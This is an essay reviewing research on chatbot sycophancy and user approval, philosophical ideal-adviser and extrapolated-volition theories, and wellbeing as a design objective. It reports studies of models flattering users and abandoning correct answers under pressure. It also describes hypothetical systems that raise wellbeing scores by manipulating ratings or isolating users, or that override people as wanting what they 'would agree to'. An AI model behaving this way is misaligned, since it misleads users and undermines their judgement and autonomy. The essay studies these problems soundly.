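Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on the stage of training that uses people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose makers had released a copy from each stage. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, adopted the user's opinions, or validated the user in personal matters. Copies trained on example replies but not yet on preferences were already at least 92% as sycophantic as copies trained on both. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

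For one of the models, SmolLM3, the score for personal matters rose from 41% to 77% when the model learned from example replies, then fell to 74% with preference training. So a company that stopped using ratings would probably still have a sycophantic chatbot.

But these results don't rule out ratings as a cause. The models learned from fixed collections of compared replies, whereas GPT-4o's update and Williams and colleagues' experiment used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Earlier ratings may also have influenced the example replies. Companies often take such replies from existing chatbots, and if approval training made those chatbots agreeable, a new model could learn to be agreeable by imitating them.

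In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used three public collections of human judgements to compare how far preferred and rejected replies agreed with the user. Because agreeing is often right, they also recorded whether the user's claim was valid.

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
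|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters playing users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (members of the public) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. In the noisy-choice model, 59% corresponds to a gap of less than 0.4 points. A gap that small could decide between two good replies, but it wouldn't make up for plain incompetence.

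Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. But when users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, raters favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, and slightly disfavored it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users of an open website, so of the three groups they are probably the most similar to people pressing a thumbs-up button. User ratings may therefore be worse than paid ratings when a user most needs correcting.

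Designers can also produce sycophancy without any ratings from people, since companies now often have a language model score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria de-emphasised them. They had picked values they expected to have this effect; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 when the user stated a belief about the answer.

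### What people think of flattering advice

Users' ratings would discourage flattery if users disliked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is and how people respond to it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 leading models requests for personal advice, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

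The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

People who had discussed a real conflict with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Making the tone warmer or colder did not change how right people felt, and neither did telling them that the advice came from a person or from an AI. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

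These experiments compared a chatbot that told people they were right with one that told them they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, which is not quite the same as preferring flattery to balanced advice. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to trust the chatbot that took their side. The imagined disputes don't have this problem, and the effects there were larger.

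In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. Three came from written instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was the model's ordinary behaviour. They first tested the personas' accuracy on questions where a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas and rated it on a five-point scale.

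| Persona | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| Normal behaviour | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The personas had about the same knowledge but differed in whether they stuck to an answer. People were least satisfied with the persona that was most reliable under pressure. They also found it less respectful, and trusted it less than the normal chatbot. But they didn't rate either sycophantic persona significantly better than the normal one.

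This doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures and the ratings came from different tasks, and there is no correct answer about the four-day week. People may also have disliked the objective persona's tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both at once. In a separate study, 198 people used the personas to get feedback on emails they had written, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever persona they used.

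### Approval in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions studied ratings that people gave a chatbot unprompted, whereas laboratory participants are asked for theirs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that risked weakening a user's own judgement. The chatbot might do this by confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user, or taking over personal decisions, for instance by writing a complete break-up message. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, because a conversation usually doesn't reveal whether any harm followed.

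Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, confirming false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

In some conversations, users had already acted on what the chatbot told them. Those who regretted sending messages it had written were much less likely than average to give a thumbs-up, but those it had helped to believe something false were still more likely than average to give one. This suggests that later ratings could catch some mistakes, but not those that users never notice. The evidence that they could catch any is partly circular, because the classifier often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people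 who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. A thumbs-up also doesn't show what the same person would have thought of a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement. The model picked the best of 32 replies to each prompt, and its choices were neither much more nor much less disempowering than replies picked at random. Other parts of the training had apparently offset the bias in users' ratings, but not enough to select for replies that protected users' judgement.

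### Evidence that flattering advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less cause for alarm. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided either without help, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this one compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot.

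If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, it should widen the gap between those who lean towards sharing a lot and those who lean towards sharing little. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted a wider gap. The table shows the actual gap in standard deviations.

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between final decisions |
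|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it reduced the gap by about a fifth and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as it would have been without any advice, so the extra flattery cancelled the reduction but did not widen the gap.

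Conlon and Schwardmann also found little demand for more flattery. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. The researchers then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had shown no clear trend since 2024.

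They suggest that people learn from the facts a chatbot provides and allow for its flattery. A user who expects a chatbot to overstate the case for her plan by two points out of ten can subtract two points from whatever it tells her. If it overstates the case by five points, her usual correction leaves her three points too confident. This would explain why an unusually sycophantic chatbot did worse than an ordinary one. It also fits the finding that advice narrowed the gap between opposite sides more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

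*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) gives examples of sceptical users from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some tested the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or pretended to be someone else. Many complained about its constant praise. People who post about sycophancy are probably better at spotting it than most users, so the forum can't show how common this scepticism is.

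### How both sets of findings could be true

Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattering advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people don't want more of it. Naveed and Fain's experiment suggests how both can be right, since satisfaction rose between the objective persona and the normal one and then levelled off. Companies that follow users' approval would therefore make a candid chatbot more flattering, but only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann think current models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best.

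If so, the absence of a trend since 2024 is only partly reassuring. It suggests that competition isn't making chatbots steadily worse, but a company that made its chatbot as candid as the objective persona might still lose users. How many it would lose depends on whether people dislike the disagreement itself or only the way the persona expresses it, and these experiments didn't test the two separately.

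The subject of the conversation probably matters too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot could often provide useful information, such as how to calculate a tax bill, and a user could ignore the praise and use the calculation. When a user asks about a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot has only her account, so once she discounts its agreement, she may have little left to learn from it. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions mostly concerned strangers and money, where people's self-image is less at stake.

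Average effects can also obscure harm to the people most at risk. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect on a typical participant in conversations of about three minutes, but the severe cases in Anthropic's data are rare, and many ran to dozens of exchanges. On the Reddit forum, people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted the affirmation that others found irritating, and it may have comforted some of them. But if they reliably reward affirmation, training could teach a chatbot that can recognise them to treat them differently, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. A chatbot may need little information to recognise them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

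## Can a system aim at what people would want on reflection?

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment trusted the chatbot that endorsed their behaviour. They might have trusted it less if they had known it was set up to take their side. This suggests that designers should aim at what users would want on reflection instead of what they immediately approve of. Philosophers have long used a similar idea to define what is good for a person, and AI researchers have proposed it as a goal for very capable systems.

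### The ideal adviser

People often want things that would do them no good. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. He adds that someone who has never tasted pineapple may benefit from eating it even without wanting it. Because of cases like these, many philosophers since Henry Sidgwick in the 1870s have argued that a person's good depends on what she would want if she were fully informed.

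A system that literally follows what a person would want if fully informed can give bad advice. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. She should look up the time, but her fully informed self already knows it and has no wish to look it up.

Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and reasoned without error. An adviser who knew when the film started would still want the uninformed person to look it up. The philosopher Connie Rosati later called such accounts ideal adviser theories.

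The video subscriber's adviser would know how much she would enjoy each programme and how tired it would leave her. The adviser would also know that the subscriber finds it hard to stop watching, so the adviser might want her to delete the app, even though a perfectly rational person could keep it and watch in moderation.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a related goal for a superintelligent AI. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

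Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. An AI following CEV would act where these wishes agreed. The extrapolation includes people's wish to be better. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

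Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong when an AI extrapolates a person's wishes:

- spread, when the extrapolation could end in several different places
- muddle, when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana
- distance, or how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now

Agreement between people depends on how strong and clear their preferences are, as well as on how many people share them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might count for less than a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that might justify protecting cheesecakes but not filling everyone's life with them. Later in the essay,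 he decides that these rules may not belong in the AI's first design because they could make that design too hard to replace.

Eliezer Yudkowsky intends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting point that could be replaced or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes called for that. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends CEV only to developers who trust their ability to align an AI with a complicated target. It predicts that nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would rule out being turned into paperclips, but would not agree on the best pizza topping.

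### Can one adviser compare every life?

Sobel called this approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To choose between life as a nun and life as a touring musician, an adviser would have to know what each is like. Sobel argues that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can prevent someone from experiencing another without bias. Someone who has spent twenty years in a convent, for example, will not experience a concert tour the way a musician would.

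The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But remembering a life of prayer after many other lives may be very different from being devout, so she might still misjudge that life. The process might also drive her insane. Even without these problems, a person's informed selves at 20 and at 60 may give conflicting advice. Sobel adds that an adviser used to near-perfection might think an ordinary person so limited that the person would be better off dead.

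Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer most of these objections with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and the versions would vote and trade influence. A version that cared a lot about her evenings and little about her career could give up its say over her career for more say over her evenings. No version would have to live every life or forget anything.

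But no version would fully understand the others' lives, and the result would depend on which versions got seats. If seven out of ten had entered the convent, they could outvote the musicians without knowing much about music. One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when it isn't accepted as a final answer to conflicts between people.

These defects matter less for CEV than for Railton's theory. Railton defines what is good for a person, so his theory has to give the right answer in every case. CEV is a method of estimating what is good for a person, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out, and an estimate can be useful without being perfect.

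In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky also questions whether living a life is the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give it to him. He would rather use his current values to judge possible future experiences, including the experience of satisfying new desires. That seems right for heroin but less clearly right for parenthood, which may change what people care about in ways they couldn't have appreciated beforehand but are later glad of.

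He suspects that the "better off dead" objection depends on the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's present position. An adviser who compared the ordinary person's possible lives with each other, rather than with the adviser's own life, would have no reason to see them all as terrible losses.

### Why should the actual person listen?

Rosati doubts that a fully informed adviser would have authority over the actual person. Suppose the subscriber's adviser has spent centuries studying and now wants her to give up television for mathematics. The subscriber may reasonably reply that this is a stranger's taste. Railton can answer that the adviser must recommend what suits the subscriber as she is, but the adviser would still judge this by standards she may not share.

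Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that a person's informed self can't want her to want something that it would be irrational for her to want. He adds that judging this requires specifying how she could rationally come to want it. If no sensible course of thought or experience would lead the subscriber from her present desires to a love of mathematics, the advice fails. This restriction gives her a reason to listen to the advice that remains.

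David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to correct those desires. He compares this to repairing a watch, which makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Sobel replies with the example of someone finding out which ice cream she likes best. No flavour is the correct one to prefer, but she still cleanses her palate between flavours so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. In the same way, better information makes people's desires respond to what their options are really like.

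Sobel's reply justifies telling the subscriber that the third episode doesn't resolve the story. It doesn't obviously justify making her more patient or less hateful, as CEV might. It also doesn't settle how much she should value pleasure and health once she understands both, a problem Infante and colleagues raised with their SuperReasoner.

### Reflection can lead to different places

Suppose the subscriber starts by thinking about how rarely she sees her friends. She joins a choir, comes to love it, and looks back on her evenings alone as a waste. Suppose instead that she starts by reading about the history of crime drama. She becomes a serious student of the genre and thinks the same evenings were well spent. Even if she eventually learned the same facts in both cases, the two versions of her might still disagree about what matters.

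One reply is that a system can act where most versions of her agree. Suppose it could simulate 100 versions, and 95 would regret watching past two in the morning on a work night, while 50 preferred singing and 50 preferred crime drama. The system could help her get to bed and leave her to choose between singing and crime drama. This would work well for an occasional warning, but a feed has to rank videos on every visit, including videos the versions disagree about.

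Designers also have to choose how to simulate reflection. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each consistent by its own standards, though he thinks they might also converge. People's approval of the method that shaped them doesn't prove the method is right, since brainwashing could also produce approval.

The most serious practical danger is that a system could use "you would agree if you understood" as an excuse to override people, since it can take any objection as proof that the person hasn't understood. Yudkowsky himself discusses this danger, and says that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people extrapolate badly and interfere too easily. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky doesn't think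 the same rule suits a superintelligence. He thinks a genie that warns Fred about a dangerous wish, then grants it because Fred insists, is little better than a murderer.

Staying close to what people already accept offers the best protection. If a video service predicts that a subscriber would want autoplay off, it can explain why and ask her. Her refusal is evidence that the prediction was wrong. Her agreement is weaker evidence that it was right if the service is very persuasive. The service could test this by giving similar subscribers an equally strong argument for keeping autoplay on. If they agreed too, their agreement would show little beyond the service's persuasiveness.

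Nobody can run this check on a wish so distant that the person can't understand it. Yudkowsky would have the system use such wishes mostly to prevent things, which is safer than using them to direct people's lives. But the system could still forbid something people want, and they might not be able to understand its reasons.

### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people about their values directly instead of having an AI simulate their reflection. In their method, moral graph elicitation, they define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to her for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only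 the second concern reflects a value, because intimacy is part of what she cares about.

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions for a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a boy who won't do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider when answering. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. In the end, 97% produced a "values card" listing these considerations, such as whether the chatbot could help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

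Participants compared the cards by judging which values were wiser. One value is wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. This happens when the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it against something else. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

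The resulting moral graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. Participants agreed, for example, that helping users articulate their own understanding was wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, D gets credit from both judgements.

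Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would let relevant experience count without anyone choosing experts in advance. In the 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 (22%). As participants added more judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

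The process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. They were also more satisfied than people in two comparison groups who submitted short statements and voted on them.

However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to the storytelling, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The researchers could test this by showing other participants equally persuasive stories in which people move in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of those changes too, the arrows would be weak evidence of wisdom.

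The researchers also tested whether the cards applied to new situations. Participants selected cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time. This may mean that the values generalise, or that the cards are vague enough to fit almost anything.

The method's advantage over CEV is that anyone can inspect and dispute an arrow. It also answers a narrower question than CEV does. Participants said how a chatbot should treat somebody else, and the graph doesn't predict what a particular subscriber would want for herself. When the paper came out, the team had not yet finished training a model on a moral graph, so it didn't know whether users would prefer such a model.

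### Thick models of value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman also co-wrote a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment*, with Zhi-Xuan and others in December 2025. It argues that AI systems and institutions need "thick models of value", which represent what people care about and why. A preference ranking looks the same whether someone puts her career before her relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Written principles, such as an AI company's constitution for its chatbot, can include reasons, but they don't distinguish a value from a slogan or a rule.

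A thick model would have to separate lasting values from fads and addictions, represent shared norms as well as individual wants, and apply both to new situations in a way that people can trace back to values they have endorsed. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without determining what anyone says. If a user asks about health, for instance, an assistant might find out that she wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. The values cards are an early example of such a model.

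They also argue that attempts to correct preferences, such as preference purification, have to take their standards from outside the preferences themselves. The same criticism applies to ideal advisers, because nothing in a set of preferences determines what counts as "full information". It also applies to thick models, because someone has to decide that love is a value and an addiction isn't, and a person who loves gambling may disagree. The advantage of a thick model is that it would make this decision visible, so people could argue about it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

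### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that alignment, the work of making AI systems act according to human values, should be based on preferences. They attribute four theses to this view, which they call the preferentist approach.

| Preferentist thesis | Their main objections | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
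| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences | People make systematic mistakes, and some values have no common scale | Models of limited reasoning, and rankings with gaps |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI accordingly | Rationality doesn't require preferences to be consistent overall, and the theory doesn't say which are acceptable | Tools with only locally consistent preferences, and systems that reason about norms |
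| AI serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences | Preferences change and can conflict across situations | Standards that suit the AI's role, such as those of a good assistant |
| AI serving many people should maximise their combined preferences | The total may not track welfare or what is acceptable, and people's values conflict | Norms that everyone affected can agree on |

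These objections are based on the view that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. A system that records only the preferences loses the reasons, which it would need when circumstances change.

If a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, a system that matched her preferences might have to choose between her wish for support tonight and her wish for a good relationship next year. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, the system would instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which might include not condemning someone after hearing only one side. The sister would also have a say in those standards, because the advice affects her.

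A defender of preferences can accept much of this criticism. A ranking with gaps is still a ranking of preferences, so the objections to the first thesis may call only for better models. The defender can also ask how people would agree on norms without consulting their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, in effect, that judging a norm is different from saying what one wants overall. A smoker may want to smoke in a restaurant and still think a ban is fair. That distinction seems sound, but a good assistant mostly helps people get what they want, so the norms of its role can't replace information about their preferences.

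Following people's preferences also protects them from other people's ideas of how they should live. If everyone affected helped set the norms for a video service, a majority could decide that nobody should watch crime shows after midnight. Agreement-based norms are most convincing where one person's use of a system affects others, and less so for what an adult watches alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, and don't claim to have settled any of these questions.

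Preferences dominated research on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Of the 94 papers the researchers read from that period, 79% didn't define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 3% gave what the researchers considered a thick description of values, meaning one that included their social context.

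The way Smart and colleagues selected papers probably raised their figures for preferences and utility. They started from four well-known papers, at least three of which describe training on human feedback, and collected work that cited them. They report average agreement of about 85% between raters, but the figures they list for 15 individual questions average about 70%. Pairs of raters agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin, so researchers who want companies to build thick models of value will need a clearer test of what counts as one.

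## Is wellbeing a safer objective than engagement?

A company that has no workable model of its users' values could aim directly at their wellbeing, usually measured by their own reports. This objective is more attractive than engagement because a video service that used it would gain nothing by keeping a subscriber awake until two in the morning. But reported wellbeing is still a proxy, and a system can raise it in ways that leave the person worse off.

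### What the objective could measure

Researchers measure wellbeing by asking people how they feel at the moment, how satisfied they are with their lives, or how well they are functioning. These measures can give different results for the same evening. A subscriber halfway through a crime show at eleven at night may be in a good mood. The next day she may be too tired to work well, while her satisfaction with her life hasn't changed.

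| Measure | How a company could collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mood through the day | Short prompts, or software that looks for emotion in what people write | Says little about the rest of her life |
| Life satisfaction | One survey question every few months | Depends on what she compares her life with |
| Functioning, such as sleep, work and time with friends | Longer surveys, or records from her devices | Intrusive, and people disagree about what to include |

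Many questionnaires combine different aspects of wellbeing. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 scale asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm and active, has woken up rested, and has had a daily life full of things that interest them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) added up the five answers to get a single score. This is convenient, but it gives waking up rested the same weight as having an interesting life, which is a judgment someone has to make.

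Software can cover far more people than surveys can. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability or dependence, without anyone reading them. Its pop-up survey got 4,076 responses. But a language model can detect only what people tell a chatbot. If a user stops mentioning that she is lonely, she may have made friends, or she may still be lonely and no longer want to talk about it.

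Following people's lives over months is expensive for researchers outside the platforms. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment to get 9,386 participants, of whom 3,739 completed the last survey. A platform could survey its own users much more cheaply, but each user would still answer only occasionally.

### Raising the score without improving the life

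A system can often raise users' ratings of their lives more easily than it can improve their lives. If a company rewards its system for high ratings, the system may learn to ask for them just after a funny video. It can also raise the average by losing users who give low ratings. Suppose five users rate their lives at 8 and five at 4, for an average of 6. If three of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to almost 7, even though nobody's life has improved. A chatbot could also flatter users before asking for a rating.

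Life satisfaction has a different weakness. People judge their lives against their hopes, so a system could raise their satisfaction by lowering those hopes. In 1890, the psychologist William James described self-esteem as success divided by "pretensions", or aspirations, and noted that a person can raise it by achieving more or by wanting less. A companion chatbot could persuade a lonely user that hardly anyone needs close friends, and she might then report greater satisfaction without having met anyone.

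The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen described deprived people who had adapted in a similar way by learning to ask for less. A system scored on contentment can raise its score by encouraging this kind of adaptation.

But adapting isn't always a mistake. Elster distinguished the fox's change of heart, which happens without his noticing, from deliberately changing one's own wants. A violinist who accepts that she will never play professionally, and comes to love teaching, has not fooled herself. People with disabilities also often report more satisfaction than others expect, and a designer who dismissed their answers as adaptation would be ignoring the people who know most about those lives. So it matters how the change came about. Someone who comes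 to terms with an illness is in a different position from someone whose app lowered her expectations because that raised its score.

A system can also supply comfort that displaces the sources of comfort a person already has. Here is an invented example. A woman starts talking to a companion app every evening, and it keeps her mood at 7 out of 10. Before she had it, her evening mood was 6, mostly thanks to friends she used to phone. She now phones them less, and the friendships lapse. The company measures the app's benefit by switching it off for a few randomly chosen users each evening and comparing their moods with everyone else's. For users like her, it gets these figures:

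| | Mood with the app | Mood without it | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| After six months | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| After a year | 7 | 4 | 3 |

According to the company's figures, the app has become three times as beneficial. But she feels no better with it than she did on the first evening, and she has lost the friends who used to keep her wellbeing at 6. If the company closes the app or changes the companion's personality, her wellbeing will drop to 4.

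The measure would also favour the wrong design. Suppose another version of the app ended each conversation by suggesting that she call someone. Her mood might be 7 with that version and still 6 without it, so its measured benefit would stay at 1. A company choosing by measured benefit would pick the version that isolates her. Measured benefit is therefore a self-defeating objective, because pursuing it reduces the good that designers chose it to measure.

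Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because by the end of the year the app has already affected the evenings without it. The company could compare its users with similar people who never had the app. They would still be at 6, so the measured benefit would be 1. That is more accurate but still looks like a success. To see the loss, the company would have to take the app away and compare the former users, at 4, with the people who never had it, at 6. It would have to keep the app away for several weeks, because some of the former users' unhappiness might come from missing the app and soon pass.

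### Would it matter if her mood stayed at 7?

Suppose the app never closes. A hedonist could say the woman has lost nothing, since her mood every evening is now 7 instead of 6. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They might feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just to feel as if they do. If he is right, the woman has lost something her mood score doesn't measure.

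People may refuse the machine partly because they dislike giving up the life they know. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in one. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Hedonists can add that people value real friends because real friends usually make them happier. These replies weaken Nozick's case against hedonism, but they give the company little support, because the woman may care about having real friends and the company can't settle the matter for her by measuring only her mood.

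Philosophers have also long worried that happiness is a bad thing to aim at. Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, observed in the 1870s that people who pursue pleasure too directly tend to miss it, a problem known as the paradox of hedonism. Someone who joins a choir because she loves music may make friends there, while someone who joins to become happier may spend rehearsals wondering whether it is working.

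The paradox shows only that people often do better by thinking about something other than happiness, not that happiness isn't good. A wellbeing objective might even avoid the paradox, because the system would aim at the user's happiness while she thought about the music. But the system needs data, and asking about her mood every night encourages her to monitor herself. In a 2003 paper, Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein described an experiment in which people listened to Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*. Those who tried to make themselves as happy as possible felt worse afterward than those who just listened. A company could ask less often, but it would then know less about how its users feel.

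### Do companion chatbots make people lonelier?

*When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) cites a survey that found more than a quarter of American adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. The psychologist Anat Perry, interviewed in the article, thinks these users may miss out on the friction that friends provide. Friends sometimes tell a person to get out of bed or to apologize to someone. If chatbots displace friends, users could lose this friction as well as company.

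Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than those who came for other reasons, and the difference was larger among those who used the chatbots intensively or shared more about themselves. Overall, people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, so heavy use alone didn't explain the difference.

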